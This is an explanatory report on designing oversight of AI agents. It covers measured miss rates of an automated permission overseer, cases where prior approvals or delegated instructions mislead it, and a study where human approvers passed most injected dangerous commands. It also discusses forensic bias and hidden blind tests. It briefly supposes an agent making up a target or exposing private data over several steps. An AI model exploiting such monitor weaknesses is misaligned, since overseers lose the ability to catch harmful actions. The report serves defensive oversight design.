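With the chosen design, the overseer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 risky ones. The true miss rate for such risky actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, because the sample was small. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than the company reported.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Past approvals can therefore mislead an overseer assessing a new action, much as past scores can mislead a judge assessing a new text.

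Leaving out tool results also makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the overseer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Similarly, when the main agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, its instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic's overseer therefore checks the assignment before the second agent receives it.

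An overseer that saw only one action at a time would miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent puts a customer list in a project folder in the morning and makes the folder public in the afternoon so that a designer can download a logo. Each action looks reasonable by itself, and the agent may have forgotten about the list. To catch the mistake, the overseer needs to know what is in the folder or what the agent did earlier. It doesn't need the agent's opinion that the folder is safe to share, or a list of previous approvals.

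Facts about the system can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an update that mainly gave the overseer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The overseer's miss rate on artificial attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The update may have included other changes, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

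### People who see a machine's score

Many systems show a person a computer's recommendation and leave the final decision to them. Stewart and Kukucka tested how this affects facial recognition, in which software compares a picture of an unknown criminal with a database and lists the most similar-looking people.

The researchers recruited 156 members of the American public for two simulated searches and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. In each search, participants compared a security camera picture with three candidates, rated each one's similarity to it from 1 to 7, and then chose a candidate or "none of them". Choosing anybody was a mistake, because the researchers had picked candidates who resembled the criminal but were presumably innocent.

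In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each a biography: one had committed similar crimes, one was in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
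| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The man with the criminal record received 43 of the 84 wrong identifications, more than the other two candidates combined. If the biographies had no effect, each candidate would have received about a third. Another 22 participants chose the man who was in prison when the crime took place. They may have noticed that he had been in prison but not when.

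The machine's scores changed how similar participants found the faces but not whom they chose. It is unclear why the biographies had more influence on decisions. The candidates in the biography task were all Black and those in the score task were all white, so the difference might come from the faces, the stories or both.

The participants weren't trained examiners, and few paid close attention. Only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. But Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment with fingerprint examiners in which researchers shuffled the results of a computer search. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and identified it more often, whether or not it matched.

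Stewart and Kukucka suggest removing the biographies altogether and using sequential unmasking for the scores, though their experiment didn't test this order. A person who reviews an agent's code could likewise record any faults before opening the automated reviewer's verdict.

They also suggest adding people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. Without them, nobody can tell at the time whether a choice is wrong. If a list contains one real suspect and five impossible ones, someone who guesses will pick an impossible one five times out of six, and the mistake will be obvious.

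### Hidden test cases

Laboratories can measure such mistakes with blind tests, in which quality staff make up a case with a known answer, give it normal paperwork and submit it as if it came from the police. Examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and may then be more careful than in ordinary casework.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began giving its analysts disguised test samples in 2015, and has included toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. By the laboratory's count, it had submitted 973 test samples by the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The disguise usually worked, but these figures don't measure how often the analysts got the right answer.

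Anthropic reports using a similar method to test people who oversee an AI agent. 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command had no effect.

Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode overseer blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught just 6 that the overseer missed, so stopping every command that either rejected would have raised the total only to 943. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who clicked through without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

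This was a company's test of its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands people would have rejected. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is low enough to show that routine human approval is weak protection. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may pay more attention to one important decision than to dozens of small ones.

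An organisation could test what its overseers should see by randomly mixing past agent actions with known outcomes, some harmful and some harmless, into the real requests they review, without telling them which are tests. Software would have to ensure that approving a test case has no effect. Half of the reviewers could see the automated verdict before deciding and half only afterwards. The organisation could then compare how many harmful actions each group missed and how many harmless ones it rejected.

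The number of test cases matters. If an overseer misses a share m of harmful actions, the chance that it catches n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of m = 0.05 and n = 59 test cases, the chance of seeing no misses is just under 5%. An organisation needs about 59 test cases without a miss to be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 1%. One person might take months to see that many, but an organisation can combine results from several reviewers, and an automated overseer can judge them all in an afternoon.

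Automated overseers need realistic test cases too, because a model may recognise an artificial one. If an overseer will judge its own work, it should be tested on its own work, given what Khullar and colleagues found. The overseer shouldn't save its verdicts on test cases to any memory it uses for real ones.

### What to show each overseer, and when

In the table below, "tested" means an experiment compared judgments made with and without the information, or with different versions of it. "Company test" means a company reports such a comparison for its own product but gives no detailed results. "Untested" means the recommendation rests on argument alone. The table includes the final decision-maker because somebody has to combine the separate judgments with everything else that is known.

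| Overseer | First | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that checks finished work | The work and the source or requirements it had to follow (tested) | An earlier reviewer's specific objections (untested) | The conversation in which it wrote the work itself (tested) |
| Model that approves actions | The user's requests and the agent's actions (company test); facts about the systems affected (untested separately) | Where the agent found a name or target, if this is unclear (untested) | The agent's arguments for the action (company test, together with tool results) |
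| Model that applies a safety policy | The request and the meaning of unfamiliar terms (tested); the policy, though the model may not follow it (tested) | Other judges' verdicts (untested) | Unrelated background (tested, with little effect on average scores) |
| Person who compares evidence | The evidence and the question (untested) | A machine's score (effect of the score tested, effect of the delay untested) | Irrelevant biography, such as a criminal record (tested) |
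| Person who approves an agent's actions | The action, what it affects and whether anyone can undo it (untested) | The automated overseer's verdict (untested) | Which requests are hidden tests (untested) |
| Person who makes the final decision | The separate first judgments (untested) | All other relevant information, including the history (untested) | Information that affects neither the facts nor the choice (untested) |
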